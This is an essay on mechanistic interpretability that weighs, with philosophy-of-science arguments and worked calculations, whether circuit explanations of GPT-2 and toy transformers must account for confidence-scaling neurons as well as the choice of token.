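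A neuron that rescales all the logits is like Lewis's wish to see friends, in that it applies equally to each option. It multiplies the logits for "Mary" and "John" by the same factor, so it cannot explain why "Mary" is ahead, but the heads that detect the second "John" can. An explanation only of which name has the higher logit can therefore leave out the scaling and still be complete.

But the same prompt raises other contrastive questions, such as why the model gives "Mary" a probability of 49% rather than 70%. Lipton discusses a particle deflected by a field, and contrasts its path with the straight line it would have followed without the field. Ablating an entropy neuron sets up the same comparison, between the probability with the neuron and without it. If the two differ, the neuron belongs in the explanation.

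Wang and colleagues' main result is that their circuit recovers 87% of the model's average logit difference, about 3.10 compared with 3.56. The sign of the logit difference is enough to show which name the circuit favours. Multiplying all the circuit's logits by 1.15 would raise the recovery to 100% without changing a single choice, so the 87% figure is partly a claim about scale. One could defend it as a rough measure of how much of the evidence for "Mary" the circuit carries, but agreement on the sign, prompt by prompt, would measure the choice more directly.

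Explaining only the winning token is also hard to justify when software samples from the distribution. At the model's average logit difference of 3.56, the wrong name, "John", would make up 2.8% of the samples that are one of the two names. Halving all the logits would keep the ranking the same but raise that share to 14.4%, about five times as high.

The effect accumulates over longer texts. If two tokens are plausible at each of 20 steps and the favourite has a probability of 90%, the chance of sampling the favourite every time is 12%. Increasing the scale by 34% raises the favourite's probability to 95% and the chance of 20 favourites in a row to 36%. A fixed sampling temperature can cancel a constant change of scale, but not one that varies with the context. A scaling mechanism that depends on context therefore helps determine which tokens appear in sampled text.

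### Whether scaling makes a substantial difference

The evidence for the second premise varies widely between models and kinds of text. Capping neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small cut the entropy by up to 70% on repeated passages, but ablating the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed it by only about 3%.

Neither figure can be assumed to hold for the indirect-object prompts. These prompts repeat one name, which is far less repetition than a repeated passage of 100 tokens. Their circuit does include induction heads, which help to activate neuron 2378, so testing whether scaling matters on these prompts would require an ablation on them.

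The result would also depend on what counts as a substantial effect. When Wang and colleagues tested whether each head in their circuit was necessary, they treated an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference as nontrivial. A neuron that changes the scale by 1% would meet that standard. But at a logit difference of 3.56, it would change the probability of "Mary" against "John" by only about 0.1 percentage points, so it could count as negligible if the effect were measured in probability.

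A neuron's measured effect also depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose a neuron halves the logits on every prompt. Replacing its activation with the average would have no effect, because the neuron already outputs the average, but setting the activation to zero would double the logits. The average is the better baseline for explaining how confidence varies between prompts, since the model could build any constant factor into the weights of its final normalization.

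### Scaling as a background condition

The third premise seems to require too much. Lipton begins his paper with the example of a fire. A spark and oxygen both cause it, but normally only the spark explains it. Researchers who explain how GPT-2 does the indirect object task likewise take for granted that it has an embedding matrix and a final normalization. Perhaps they can also take for granted a neuron that adjusts confidence on all kinds of text.

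*Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) offers some support for this. It defends a view, developed by Carl Craver and David Kaplan, that an explanation of how a mechanism works must reveal something about the mechanism's parts but need not describe all of them. On this view, adding details improves an explanation only if they are relevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver also accepts that there are legitimate practical reasons for leaving out details.

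Siegel and Craver also quote a definition that seems to place scaling outside the mechanism. Under this definition, a purely phenomenal model covers the "inputs to, modulators of, and outputs from" a mechanism but explains nothing about how it works. One could then regard the name-moving heads as the mechanism and an entropy neuron as a modulator, like a radio's volume control, which changes the loudness but not the station.

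But this doesn't make the neuron irrelevant. If even a bare description of what the mechanism does should include a modulator, then an account that omits it describes the behaviour incompletely. Relevance also depends on the phenomenon, according to Siegel and Craver, who adopt the view that a factor is causally relevant if intervening on it would change the outcome. Ablating an entropy neuron may change the probability of "Mary" without changing whether "Mary" is more probable than "John", so the neuron can be relevant to the probability but not to the order.

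A component that is useful for many tasks can still belong in the circuit for one of them. Induction heads work on all kinds of repeated text, but Wang and colleagues include two of them in the indirect object circuit because they pass on the position of the first "John". The same reasoning applies to general-purpose neurons.

A more useful criterion is whether the component varies between the cases being compared. Oxygen is normally present whether or not there is a fire, so it usually doesn't explain why one started. If it leaked into a chamber that normally has none and a fire started, the leak would be the natural explanation. Similarly, an entropy neuron with the same activation on every indirect object prompt is a background condition for differences between those prompts. If its activation rises on prompts where the model often errs, it helps explain why the model is less confident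 on them. Replacing its activation with its average over indirect object prompts and measuring how much each prompt's output changes would show which case applies.

To explain why a model's logits grow or shrink, a researcher has to identify the neurons involved, the directions they write to and the normalization that turns those writes into a smaller or larger scale. Adding that the model "has an internal temperature" would not be enough, because a fitted temperature only describes the size of the change. Siegel and Craver give the example of explaining why a sleeping pill works by its "dormitive virtue", which also merely redescribes the effect.

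One way to check such an explanation is to see whether it gives the right quantities. *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* (2022) argues that simulations can show whether the parts in an explanation are sufficient to produce the phenomenon. For indirect objects, this would mean running the proposed circuit and checking whether it gives "Mary" a probability of about 49%, not just whether it makes "Mary" more likely than "John".

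### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues' circuit covers more than the choice, since it includes the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower confidence in the right name. They compared it with a simpler circuit without these heads or the Backup Name Mover Heads. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the model's average logit difference, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. Leaving out the negative heads should raise the logit difference and leaving out the backups should lower it, so the two omissions may have cancelled out. The simpler circuit's faithfulness score did not reveal that it was less complete, but random knockouts and knockouts of whole classes of heads did.

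Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the full circuit's connections without much change in faithfulness, so some of them are unnecessary. A circuit can be incomplete and still have superfluous parts, because it may lack a backup pathway while keeping a weak connection. Neither finding settles whether scaling matters on this task. The greedy knockouts show that the account of the attention heads has gaps, but a separate test is needed to determine whether it must also include entropy neurons.

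### Circuits for copying

The argument for including confidence scaling is much stronger for repeated text in GPT-2 Small, where the induction heads that favour the copied token also activate neuron 2378, which lowers the model's confidence in that token. An account of the heads alone would explain which token the model copies but would overestimate how confident the model is in it.

The best-tested induction circuit comes from a toy transformer. Shi and colleagues score it by the log-probability of the correct token, which changes when the logits are scaled. The circuit passed their independence test. After removing it, they found no evidence that the remaining network's performance depended on the full model's. This suggests that the circuit captures most of what matters for copying in that model, although they did not measure how often their test would miss a real dependence. A toy model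 may also have no counterpart to neuron 2378.

In larger models, even the copying part of the explanation may not be unique. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) gave five Pythia models sequences such as "A B C D … A B C", where the right continuation is "D". They ran ACDC separately on rare, common and mixed tokens, three times each, and obtained 75 circuits. Circuits for tokens of different frequency had different connections, but connections from one group generally also worked for the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

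Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a search selects one of many interchangeable circuits, so completeness can't mean that a circuit is the only one that works. However, they compared performance across groups by accuracy, so circuits that seem interchangeable for copying could still give the copied token different probabilities. Their other tests, which exchanged internal representations, make it more likely that the circuits perform the same copying computation, but do not establish that they scale confidence equally.

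### A task with one right answer

Shi and colleagues note that circuit research has been especially successful with small transformers that perform algorithmic tasks. In modular addition, a typical example, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. Each pair of numbers has only one correct answer, whereas a sentence can often continue with any of several words.

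Suppose the network's logit for the right answer is always ahead of the other 112 by the same margin $m$. The right answer then has a probability of $1/(1+112e^{-m})$:

| Margin | Accuracy | Probability of the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 57.0% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.005 |
| 20 | 100% | 99.99998% | 0.0000002 |

Once the network answers every training example correctly, a larger scale always lowers the loss, whereas for text there is a finite optimum because the model has to allow for several continuations. Weight decay or the end of training stops the scale from growing, but the final scale does not reflect uncertainty about the answer. An account of the choice can therefore be a complete explanation of how the network adds, even without a mechanism that adjusts confidence to the input.

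Scale still matters for explaining the loss or sampling answers. If a network always ranks the right answer first by a margin of 5, sampling from it would give a wrong answer 43% of the time.

Confidence can also depend on how the network makes its choice. A network that adds $a$ and $b$ modulo 113 could give each answer $c$ the logit $s\cos(2\pi(a+b-c)/113)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. But this wave is so flat near its peak that $s$ would have to be about 6,500 for a margin of 10 over the neighbouring answers. Adding waves of higher frequency widens the margin without changing which answer has the highest logit. An explanation that covers only the choice of answer would miss the purpose of these extra waves, even though they do not scale the logits by a common factor.

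Success on modular addition is therefore weak evidence that explaining only the choice of token is enough for a language model. The task lacks the uncertainty that would make it useful for a model to adjust its confidence across contexts.

### What an account of the choice can predict

Suppose a circuit explanation gives the right direction $u$ for every prompt but not the length $s$. It then cannot distinguish the logits 4, 3 and 1 from the same logits halved. The table shows what it can predict for these logits.

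| Quantity | Original scale | Half the scale | Predictable without the scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | first token | first token | yes |
| First token's share of 1,000 samples | about 705 | about 547 | no, only that it is the most frequent |
| Loss if the first token comes next | 0.35 | 0.60 | no |
| Loss if the second token comes next | 1.35 | 1.10 | no |
| Decision to abstain below 60% | answers | abstains | no |

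A circuit that explains only the choice of token is enough to explain greedy output, where the software always takes the top token. This holds for whole generated texts if the component the circuit omits is a final-layer neuron that only scales confidence. No later layer uses the neuron's output, so it could affect later tokens only by changing which token the software picks now.

The indirect object circuit explains only part of the model's choice, because it compares only two names. It can predict that the model will prefer "Mary" to "John", but not that it will prefer "Mary" to every other word. Its predictions about the two names can still be informative. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues repeated both names by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. The share of prompts on which the model preferred "John" rose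 from 0.7% to 23.4%. Rescaling cannot reverse the sign of a logit difference, so the added sentence changed the model's choice between the names, as the circuit would lead one to expect.

The probability of "Mary" also fell, from 49% to 36%, and no one could calculate that figure from an account of the choice between two names. Wang and colleagues add that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also note that the S-Inhibition Heads also attend to the second "Mary", which their analysis does not cover.

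Abstention is the clearest example of what a circuit that explains only the choice leaves out. If $u$ is known and has a single highest entry, varying $s$ can give the top token any probability between $1/V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, and 1, so $u$ alone doesn't determine whether that probability is above or below a threshold in that range. If $s$ depended only on $u$, or stayed the same across prompts, a researcher could measure it on some prompts and use it to predict abstentions on others. Where $s$ varies for other reasons, the prediction also requires knowing what sets $s$ on each prompt.
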